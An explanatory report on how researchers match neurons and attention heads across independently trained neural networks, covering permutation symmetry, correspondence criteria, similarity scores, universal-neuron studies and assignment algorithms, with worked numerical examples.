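# Matching neurons and attention heads across neural networks, and when repeated units leave the match undetermined

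## What it means for a unit in one network to correspond to a unit in another

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also have attention heads. A head works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes how much to draw on each earlier token and carries over information in those proportions. In this report, "unit" means either a neuron or a head.

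Training begins with random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit the data. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and the random seed is the number that fixes its random choices, above all the starting weights. Some developers publish several runs of one design. For example, Pythia, a public family of language models that Rivière and Trott (2025) used in *Start Making Sense(s)*, offers nine runs with nine different seeds. Networks of the same design that start from different random weights are called independent runs. They tend to end up about equally accurate, and people who look inside them often find units that seem alike, so they may say that a neuron or head in one run corresponds to one in another. "Corresponds" can mean several different things here, and the numbering of the units is not evidence that two units correspond.

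### Why "neuron 2" names nothing across networks

A simple example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and one output. Its activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

| | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Bias | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2, −1 | 0 | 3 |
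| Neuron 2 | 1, 1 | −1 | −2 |

For the input (2, 1), neuron 1 gives ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 and neuron 2 gives ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2, so the output is 3·3 − 2·2 = 5. Swapping the two rows puts the old neuron 2 first, and the network computes −2·2 + 3·3, which is still 5. For the input (0, 3), the output is −4 in either order. The two networks give the same output for every input because the swap only changes the order of the terms in a sum. The swap must move each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together. Swapping only the incoming weights and biases changes the output for (2, 1) to 3·2 − 2·3 = 0.

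*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general case for a hidden layer of N neurons:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma\!\left(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top}x+b_{\pi(j)}\right)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{j}\,\sigma\!\left(w_{j}^{\top}x+b_{j}\right)$$

Here w and b are a neuron's incoming weights and bias, a its outgoing weights, σ the activation function, and π any reordering of the N neurons. Researchers call this permutation symmetry, and *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits Hecht-Nielsen with observing it in 1990. It holds for any activation function. A layer of d neurons has d! equivalent orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so two neurons have 2 and ten have 3,628,800. In a ReLU network, a neuron's weights can also be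 rescaled without changing the output. Doubling neuron 1's incoming weights to (4, −2) and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 leaves the output at 5, so two copies of the same neuron can have different weights.

With the usual random starts, training does not favor one ordering of the neurons in a layer. Initialization draws every neuron's starting weights in a layer from the same distribution, so a start with two neurons swapped is exactly as likely as the original, and ordinary gradient training carries the swap through to the finished network. The label "neuron 2" therefore identifies a neuron only within one network and cannot be used to match neurons across independent runs.

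The index of an attention head within its layer is also arbitrary in the standard transformer, as Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, and only some modified designs give it a meaning. The layer number is meaningful, because later layers work on what earlier layers have produced. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), for example, describes a small transformer with two layers of eight heads. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 (layer 0, heads 1 and 4) are previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, they attend to the token that followed it then, which helps to predict the next one. If that model were retrained from another seed, layer 1 may well have induction heads again, but there is no reason to expect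 them at 6 and 7.

Permutation symmetry also makes it unreliable to compare weights index by index. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a simple random process with four states. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, yet their weights had a cosine similarity near zero (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). This alone is little evidence that their mechanisms differ, because shuffling the units of a single network can also produce a very low similarity. Schiffman's networks for modular addition (addition on a clock face) give better evidence of a real difference. They all added using rotations, but different runs used different sets of rotations, and renumbering the units cannot remove that difference.

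### Same job, same place, same origin

Having the same number doesn't make units in two networks correspond, so a claim that they do needs another basis. A researcher might mean that the two units do the same job, for instance that both copy a word from earlier in the text. Or the researcher might mean that they hold the same place among other units, with the same depth in the network and the same kind of unit feeding them. Or the two might have the same origin, meaning that both derive, by further training or copying, from one unit in an earlier network. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

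Biologists have terms for two kinds of correspondence between body parts. Homology is similarity due to descent from a common ancestor. The human arm, the whale's flipper and the bat's wing are homologous because they all come from the forelimb of an early four-legged animal. Analogy is similarity of function without such descent, as with the wings of birds and insects, and it arises through convergent evolution. Homologous parts can have different functions. For example, two of the small bones in the mammalian ear are homologous with bones in a lizard's jaw. Whether parts count as homologous or analogous can also depend on how they are described, since the wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs but only analogous as wings.

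Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, define homology between language models strictly by descent. Two models are homologous if their weights come from the same earlier weights, whether by fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), pruning or some other route. Sharing only random starting weights is enough, but models with different starting weights are never homologous, however much training data they have in common. On this definition, no unit in one independent run is homologous to any unit in another, so any similarity between them is convergence.

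Kist (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, uses the same vocabulary more loosely, calling whole designs homologous when they share a blueprint, as the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 do. Kist adds that the comparison with biology is conceptual, not literal. Kist would therefore call two copies of ResNet-50 that start from different seeds homologous, while Zhang and Goldstein would call them unrelated. The stricter usage is more helpful for single units. A shared blueprint only guarantees that both networks have, say, eight heads in a layer, and because of permutation symmetry, that doesn't determine which heads correspond.

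A unit that developed from a unit in another network does not necessarily do the same job either. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) describes three language models, each trained further from the one before, so the head at a given layer and index in one model developed from the head at the same position in its predecessor. To test whether these heads still behaved alike, the researchers adapted all three models to the same chemistry task, gave them the same input and compared the heads' attention patterns, which were similar.

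Whether two units are alike through inheritance or arose independently affects what one can infer from the likeness. In *Homology Thinking*, the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky says that homology explanations cite a trait's history to explain its properties, and contrasts them with explanations by analogy. Suppose two networks contain nearly identical heads. If one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other, inheritance explains the likeness, which is then no evidence about whether the task requires such a head. If the networks were trained independently, the likeness is some evidence that the data, the design or the training method favours such a head. In the rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Chris Olah (2021) compared features that recur across models to convergent evolution, but cautioned that the familiar biological cases, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins,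 are convergences of capability, whereas a recurring feature is internal, closer to two species evolving the same chemical.

Convergence can also be partial. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999 and found the same periodic pattern, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in every system tested. The pattern appeared even in the raw frequencies of number tokens in the training text. The paper then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from the representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for remainders after division by 10. An LSTM (an older, recurrent design) trained on the same data scored at chance, although its signal at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Matching the two systems by their periodic signal would therefore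 miss a large difference in what a linear classifier can read from them.

### Trott's five axes of correspondence

Trott takes a cue from neuroscientists, who never meet the same brain twice and still speak of the same cell types, relying on gene expression, connections, timing and putative function. For language models Trott proposes five axes along which a finding about one model might hold in another:

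1. Functional: the units meet the same functional definition, wherever they sit. Induction heads qualify, since researchers have found heads that fit the definition in models of many sizes. In a plain-language companion piece, Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives a test: knocking out each circuit should change each model's behaviour in a similar way.
2. Developmental: the units appear at a similar point in training. A claim of this kind would be that heads with a certain function emerge after about two billion tokens of text in every model examined.
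3. Positional: the units sit at similar depth. Depth may be absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always halfway up), and in models with different numbers of layers the two come apart. Induction heads tend to occupy similar relative positions.
4. Relational: the units stand in the same relations to other units. An induction head works together with a previous-token head, so one can look for heads of the one kind in the layer just after heads of the other.
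5. Configurational: the units occupy a similar region of weight-space, the space in which every weight is a coordinate. The example claim is that heads with a certain function always lie in one such region. As far as Trott knows, nobody has tested this for induction heads.

The configurational axis needs more care than the others. The two orderings of the small network above compute the same function but are different points in weight-space, so a claim about regions of weight-space can hold across seeds only if it stays true when the units are renumbered.

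None of the five axes is descent. The developmental axis concerns timing, and two independent runs can form an induction head at the same step without sharing any weights. Omitting descent is reasonable because Trott's question is mostly about models with no shared ancestor, but it makes the scheme somewhat different from classical homology. When the anatomist Richard Owen brought that term into biology in 1843, he meant the same organ "under every variety of form and function", and identified it by position, development and composition. Trott's list includes axes close to all three, but puts function, which Owen set aside, first.

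### Whether function is enough

Trott partly accepts the objection that the functional axis is enough and the other four are unnecessary, calling functional alignment "probably the only strictly necessary axis" for saying that two circuits implement the same function, since different systems often reach the same goal by different means. The other axes help organise comparison. Learning that two circuits meet the same functional definition but arise at different times is informative, particularly if some other difference between the models explains the gap. Agreement on several axes also gives more confidence in the match than agreement on one. The axes can disagree, though. Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads varied much less across seeds than their location.

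A stronger reason for wanting more than function is that a functional label is only as good as the test behind it. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that help a model settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In the smallest Pythia model, one head put on average 0.76 of its attention on the clarifying word. But the clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would also score well. When the researchers moved the clue or changed its part of speech, the small model's heads were only weakly robust, while several heads in a larger Pythia model held up. Judged by the first test alone, heads from the two models would have seemed to do the same thing.

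"The same job" may also mean producing the same results or following the same procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. Four of their six algorithms sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. They generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, and computed a score that is near 1 when two sets of variants can't be told apart by the models' internal activity and near 0 when they can. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones. It also separated trained models that perform the same task. GPT-2 and Pythia models can both finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary", but earlier studies had found that the two families use different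 circuits to do it. The score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A knock-out test could miss such differences, because removing a needed part from a sorting network and from a counting network may ruin both in much the same way.

Even a good functional definition can fail to identify a unit's counterpart. The two-layer model described earlier has two induction heads. If a second run also has two, comparing them on the functional axis shows that both runs contain induction heads, but not which head in the second run corresponds to 1:6. A similar problem arises in biology with serial homology, the likeness among repeated parts of one body, such as a centipede's legs. Matching units one to one requires further evidence from place, relations, finer behaviour or ancestry, and sometimes there may be none.

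### Why interpretability needs an answer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. They often look for a circuit, a small set of connected units that carries out some task. Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of one Pythia model link adjectives to their nouns. Taken literally, this finding is about one set of weights. It can be extended to other models only if there is a way to find those heads again, and a reader who retrained the model would not know where to look.

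Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ask whether two teams using the same design and the same data would get the same attention heads. They give the example of a model trained on medical data that contains a neat circuit behind its diagnoses, and argue that nobody should treat the circuit as an account of the disease unless it returns under other seeds. Schiffman describes the general risk as one of describing "accidents of one training run". The size of that risk is a long-standing empirical question. Li and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, found that separately trained networks reliably share some features and not others. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes "weak universality", the view that common principles govern how networks solve a task while the particular circuits vary with seed and design.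 If that is right, some searches for a counterpart will fail because no counterpart exists.

Trott rejects the suggestion that interpretability should study only individual models, arguing that the field plainly aims at general claims and would be far less tractable if researchers had to start over for each important model. Better automation weakens the second point, since software that finds circuits quickly could run on every new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the models agree and differ, which seems right but is a more modest case for the axes. Trott also acknowledges that most models come without alternative seeds or saved copies from training. This limits which axes anyone can check for a given model, though position and relations can be checked without any training history.

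Some findings can be transferred between models without matching units. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between different models' residual streams, the running vectors to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Across 110 pairs of models, they used these maps to transfer, among other things, a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, although how much carried over depended on the text used to fit the map. Such a map may be enough for a finding about a direction in the whole activation space, but not for a finding about a particular head, because it does not identify which head in the other model to examine or switch off.

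## Scoring how alike two neurons are

To find a neuron's counterpart in another run, a researcher needs a similarity score, a number for how alike two neurons are. The usual score compares their activations, the values they output. Both networks process the same inputs, such as the same pages of text, and the researcher records each neuron's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation of the two records:

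$$r=\frac{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)^2\;\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2}}$$

Here u and v are the activations of the two neurons at token t, and the bars mark averages over all tokens. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is high when both neurons rise above their own averages at the same tokens. Suppose a text has five tokens, and neuron A in one network has two possible counterparts in another.

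| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A (network 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron B (network 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Neuron C (network 2) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A's differences from its average are −1, −1, 0, 3 and −1, and B's are −3, −1, −1, 7 and −2. The products add up to 27 and the squares to 12 and 64, so the correlation is 27/√(12·64) = 0.97. For A and C it is −4/√(12·12) = −0.33, so B is the best match. B's activations are larger than A's, but that doesn't affect the score, which is the reason *Convergent Learning* gives for using correlation. Correlation suits ReLU networks well because rescaling a neuron's weights can change the size of its activations without changing the network's output.

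### Mutual information, weights and activation regions

Correlation only detects straight-line relationships. Mutual information is more general, and measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about the other's:

$$I(U;V)=\sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

where p(u,v) is how often the two values occur together. Suppose one neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a second neuron is active only when the first is at 1. Their correlation is exactly 0, yet the first neuron's value fixes the second's, and their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the most that this second neuron allows. On the other hand, mutual information ignores direction. A neuron has as much of it with its mirror image (correlation −1) as with an identical copy. It is also slower to compute. *Convergent Learning* tried both scores on image classifiers, and in the first layer seven of the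 eight best-matched pairs were the same either way.

Neither score measures what a neuron's activation does to the rest of the network. Two neurons can fire on exactly the same tokens while one makes a certain next word more likely and the other makes it less likely. This difference would show up only in their outgoing weights.

Comparing weights directly needs no data, but the result depends on the order of the neurons in the layer below, which is arbitrary. A neuron's incoming weights form a list with one entry for each of those neurons. In the earlier two-neuron example, the output's incoming weights from neurons 1 and 2 are (3, −2). Swapping the two neurons changes the list to (−2, 3). The cosine similarity of these two lists is −12/13 ≈ −0.92, although the output is the same for every input. Rescaling also lowers the similarity, but less here. The rescaled version, with weights (1.5,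 −2), has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the original.

Researchers can compare the raw weights of independently trained networks only if the neighbouring layers share a basis, meaning that each position in a weight vector refers to the same thing in both networks. Incoming weights in the first layer of an image classifier meet this condition because they all refer to the same pixels. Deeper layers meet it only after someone has matched the layer below and put it in the same order. A transformer's neurons read from and write to the residual stream, whose coordinates are also arbitrary across seeds. One way around this is to describe a neuron's outgoing weights by their effect on each vocabulary entry, since runs with the same tokenizer share a vocabulary. Even with a shared basis, comparing weights doesn't account for which inputs actually occur. Two neurons with quite different weights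 can behave alike on real text if the signals they read usually appear together.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes a score based on when neurons switch on. A ReLU neuron's activation region is the side of a boundary in its input space where the neuron is on. In practice, Kutomanov records whether each neuron is on or off at many sample points. Among the points where at least one of two neurons is on, the distance between them is the fraction where only one is on (the Jaccard distance). In the example above, A is on at tokens 3 and 4 and B at tokens 2 to 5, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5. The same pair's correlation was 0.97. The score treats B's weak response at token 5 the same as its strong response at token 4, and like correlation it ignores outgoing weights.

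Kutomanov tested the method on two networks with 32 hidden neurons each, trained to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. After one-to-one matching, the average distance between partners was 0.156, which Kutomanov reads as fairly high similarity. The closest pair had a distance of 0.005, but two pairs had distances above 0.8 and can hardly count as counterparts. A faster estimate of the distances gave an average of 0.170 and changed the partners of 4 of the 32 neurons. The experiment had no untrained networks for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the similarity would arise by chance. The method also assumes ReLU, and many language models use smoother activation functions that have no sharp off state.

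### Why the best of thousands of candidates looks good

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated each neuron in one GPT-2 run with every neuron in another and kept the highest value. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so the highest value can be large by chance. With 100 independent inputs, two unrelated neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, but the highest of 98,304 such correlations would be about 0.4.

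More data makes such chance correlations negligible. With 100 million independent tokens, the highest would be below 0.001. But more data does not remove correlations that arise because many signals in a language model depend on common properties of text, such as a token's position or whether it has a capital letter. A neuron may therefore correlate moderately with a great many signals in another network. A correlation of 0.4 over 100 million tokens is too high to be chance, but it may only show that the other network has related information spread over many neurons.

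To deal with this, Gurnee and colleagues compare the best match with a baseline. They multiply the activations of each layer in the other network by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. A random mixture of all the neurons in the layer takes the place of each neuron. The mixtures together hold the same information as the layer, but no single one of them is a neuron that training produced. The excess correlation of neuron i is the amount by which its best match among real neurons beats its best match among mixtures, averaged over the other models M:

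$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation with a real neuron and ρ̄ the correlation with a mixture. If a neuron's best matches in four other runs average 0.77 and its best mixtures average 0.22, its excess correlation is 0.55.

This baseline rises when a layer contains repeated units. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons with equal variance, one of which carries a certain signal while the rest are unrelated to it and to each other. The best of 4,096 random mixtures will correlate with that signal at only about 0.05. If 100 of the neurons carry the signal, the best mixture reaches nearly 0.5. A neuron with a perfect counterpart would then have an excess correlation of only about 0.5, so a fixed cut-off at that level could reject it because so many neurons match it.

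Rescaling the scores against a baseline would help. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for whole representations. It shuffles the inputs of one network so that they no longer line up with the other's, and takes a high percentile of the resulting scores as the baseline. It then sets scores below the baseline to 0 and stretches the rest so that a perfect score stays at 1. With a baseline of 0.5, a correlation of 0.75 would become 0.5. Researchers could stretch scores above a rotation baseline in the same way. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that if the real score is the highest over many pairs of layers, the shuffled score must be the highest over the same pairs. For neurons, this means repeating the whole search on the shuffled data.

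Shuffling is the weaker test, however. A neuron that beats the shuffled baseline has some relation to the other network's activity. Beating the rotation baseline requires it to match a particular neuron better than it matches arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which is closer to the evidence needed to support a claim about single neurons.

### How many neurons recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues applied their score to five GPT-2 runs with different seeds, at two sizes, using 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Storing every activation of two GPT-2 Medium runs would have taken about 79 terabytes at four bytes each, so they kept running totals and computed the correlations from those at the end. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one GPT-2 Medium run, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was 1.26%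 in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small, which the study summarizes as a range of 1 to 5%.

These neurons are silent most of the time and occasionally fire strongly. They were usually easy to interpret. For example, one fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. Their matches were also fairly consistent across the four other runs. A universal neuron's best-match correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar one. Across all neurons, the best matches tended to lie at similar depth, which gives some support to Trott's positional axis.

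Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for universality. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, show how much the threshold matters. They examined five GPT-2 Small runs at three points in training, with 5 million tokens, and reported the percentage of universal neurons at three thresholds:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.6 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.4 |
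|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

The share of universal neurons grows with training at every threshold, and most universal neurons remain universal at the next checkpoint. But at 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five, a much larger change than 200,000 steps of training make. Nandan and colleagues also defined universality slightly differently from the 2024 study. They scored each pair of runs separately, so a neuron could be universal with respect to one run and not another, whereas the 2024 study averaged over four runs. Their 5.71% and the earlier 4.16% for GPT-2 Small therefore measure slightly different things.

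Why did GPT-2 Small have so many more universal neurons than GPT-2 Medium? Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the share might fall as models grow, but had too few models to tell. It does fall, according to Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They count a pair of neurons when each is the other's best match by correlation, with no minimum score. For pairs of Pythia runs that differ only in seed, they found:

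| Model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of matches rises with network size, but more slowly than the number of neurons. The same held for matches between different families of language models, with up to about 30 billion parameters. The number of matches between families grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so doubling the neurons multiplied the matches by about 1.4 to 1.6. Shuffling the inputs left only 20 to 100 matches, with no clear trend.

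For Pythia-160M, this criterion gives 8.6%, against 1.26% under the excess-correlation rule. Much of that gap presumably comes from the definitions, since two neurons can be each other's best match even when their correlation is quite low. The percentage of neurons reported to recur across seeds is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

A low score does not show that the other network lacks the feature, either. Dravid and colleagues model a neuron as a shared feature plus interference from other features that differs between runs. If s and s′ are the ratios of signal to interference in the two neurons (as variances), their expected correlation is

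$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

If the shared feature contributes nine times as much variance as interference does in both neurons, their correlation is 0.9. If the two contribute equally, the correlation is 0.5, even though both networks represent the feature. Many unmatched neurons may be mixtures of this kind that differ between training runs. That would explain why the neurons that match are usually easy to interpret.

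### Whether the shared neurons matter

A neuron can recur in every run and still contribute little to the output. To test whether universal neurons affect the output, Nandan and colleagues set all their activations to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then did the same with all the non-universal neurons. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing the others had little effect.

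The two sets differed in size. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, of which about 2,100 were universal at 300,000 steps and about 34,800 were not. Removing more neurons normally does more damage, but here removing the smaller set did more, so the difference in size cannot explain the result and, taken at face value, strengthens the case. But the result also implies that GPT-2 Small predicts text almost as well with some 94% of these neurons switched off, which is surprising enough to need replication. A random set of 2,100 non-universal neurons would have been a more informative control.

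Dravid and colleagues ran a test of that kind on Pythia-160M. They removed the 2,672 neurons that had matches in GPT-2, and compared the effect with that of removing each of five control sets, which contained the same number of unmatched neurons with the same distribution over layers. Removing the matched neurons worsened the model's predictions much more than removing the controls did. Controlling for layer is important because Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons in the first layer had a far greater effect than those in deeper layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which may explain the damage whether or not other runs share those neurons. Using controls with equally large weights would test this.

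Removing neurons one at a time can mislead in the opposite direction, because similar neurons may make up for the one removed. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to be duplicates, with several in one network firing on the same token. Yet when they compared these neurons by weights, very few were literal copies. They suggest that the apparent duplicates may agree on common features and differ on rarer ones, or that each computes the same feature with its own errors. Two neurons can therefore count as repeated units when scored by what they fire on, but as distinct when scored by their weights.

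### Matching across different designs

Correlation can compare neurons in networks with different designs, as long as the networks receive the same inputs. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used it to match neurons across eight vision models that differ in architecture and training, including classifiers, models trained without labels, and GANs, which generate images. Because the models' layers divide an image into grids of different sizes, the method enlarges the coarser grid to fit the finer one, then correlates activations over all images and positions. A GAN takes random numbers as input instead of images, so the researchers had it generate 1,600 images and fed those to the other models.

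The method keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches. It typically finds about 50 shared concepts for a given set of models and images, including object parts, contours and colours. Several neurons in one model often express the same concept, so the method groups them into clusters instead of choosing one. The results are good evidence that very different networks develop similar neurons, but they don't determine which neuron corresponds to which within a cluster.

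Language models pose a similar difficulty when their tokenizers split text differently. Dravid and colleagues cut the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary and average each neuron's activations within each piece.

### How the choice of inputs changes the score

Every activation-based score depends on the inputs used to compute it. In the five-token example, removing token 4 lowers the correlation between A and B from 0.97 to 0.52. Scores for neurons that rarely fire are especially sensitive to the choice of inputs, and most of the universal neurons in the GPT-2 studies rarely fire. If a neuron responds only to JavaScript, a sample without code gives no evidence about its counterpart.

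Some tokens can also inflate the score. Gurnee and colleagues left out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each text. They had found 105 neurons that respond to this marker, and a match based on it would show little else about the two neurons. Kutomanov's test includes too many uninformative points. It samples a square evenly, but the ellipse takes up only about 9% of the square, so the distances mostly reflect agreement far from the region that the networks had to learn.

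A larger sample makes the matches more stable. Dravid and colleagues varied the sample from a thousand to 100 million tokens for one pair of models with about 7 billion parameters each, and the set of matched neurons changed less and less as the sample grew. They settled on 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation. The type of input matters even in large samples. When they matched two vision models on generated instead of real images, they found about 93% as many pairs, with an overlap (shared pairs divided by all pairs found) of roughly 0.8. About 86 of every 100 pairs found with real images therefore also appeared with generated ones. They call the effect modest, which is fair for a count of shared neurons, but a 14% chance of losing a match by changing the images is considerable for a claim about one particular pair.

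## Turning scores into a pairing

A table of similarity scores does not by itself settle which neuron is the counterpart of which. There are several rules for reading pairs off the table, and they can disagree. Take two networks, A and B, with three neurons each in the layer under study:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

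The best-match rule pairs each A neuron with its highest-scoring B neuron. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total score of 2.45, and leaves B2 unmatched. Starting from B instead changes the result, pairing both B1 and B2 with A1 and giving a total of 2.40. Dravid and colleagues' rule, which keeps only mutual best matches, pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3 and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched.

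A one-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once. Greedy pairing builds one quickly by repeatedly pairing the two unmatched neurons with the highest score. Here it pairs A1 with B1 (0.90) and A3 with B3 (0.70), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.30), for a total of 1.90. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead lowers A1's score by 0.10 but raises A2's by 0.55. The total rises to 2.35, the highest of the six possible one-to-one pairings.

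So A1's partner is B2 in the best one-to-one matching and B1 under every other rule. The best one-to-one matching has the highest total score for the layer, but it can pair a neuron with a unit other than its most similar counterpart. B1 is the one to look at when checking only whether A1's behaviour recurs in network B, while putting B's whole layer in the same order as A's requires the matching with total 2.35.

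### The assignment problem

Mathematicians call the search for that matching the assignment problem. With n neurons on each side and s(i, j) as the score of neurons i and j, the task is to find the reordering π that gives

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(i,\pi(i)\big)$$

Trying all n! reorderings is impractical even for small layers, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly as n³. It relies on the fact that subtracting the same number from every entry in a row or column doesn't change which pairing is best. Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so the subtraction changes every pairing's total by the same amount. The algorithm runs as follows on the example.

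1. Replace each score by its shortfall from the highest score in its row. The aim is now the smallest total. The rows become (0, 0.10, 0.80), (0, 0.55, 0.65) and (0.50, 0.30, 0).
2. Subtract from each column its smallest entry. Only the B2 column changes, by 0.10, and the rows become (0, 0, 0.80), (0, 0.45, 0.65) and (0.50, 0.20, 0).
3. Look for a complete pairing made only of zeros. No entry is negative, so no pairing can do better than zero. A2's only zero is at B1, which leaves B2 for A1 and B3 for A3. This is the pairing that scores 2.35.
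4. If the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, cover them all with as few rows and columns as possible. Subtract the smallest uncovered entry from every uncovered entry, add it wherever a covered row crosses a covered column, and go back to step 3. The example doesn't need this step.

The language model GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. Because the work grows as n³, matching all its neurons in one table would take up to 24² = 576 times as much work as matching them layer by layer. The table would have nearly ten billion entries.

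### Best match against one-to-one in real networks

*Convergent Learning*, the founding experiment in this area, trained four image classifiers from different random starts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The design followed AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, and had five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. The unit in such a layer is a channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. AlexNet splits some layers into two halves with limited connections between them. The researchers removed this split so that any grouping of channels would have to come from training. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

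They correlated every channel in one network with every channel in the same layer of another, over the whole ImageNet validation set, and paired the channels both by best match and one to one. (The paper credits the one-to-one pairing to the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm. In its standard form that algorithm maximizes the number of pairs and not their total score, so anyone repeating the work should use the Hungarian algorithm or a relative.)

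In conv1, which has 96 channels, best-match correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The best-match and one-to-one rules chose the same partner for most channels, particularly where the correlation was high. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse, perhaps because the two networks have different numbers of filters for the same kind of pattern. One-to-one matching gives every unit a partner even when no good one exists, so each pair's score is needed to judge the match.

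The results also varied a great deal by layer. The share of channels with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 was:

| Layer | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share without a partner | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

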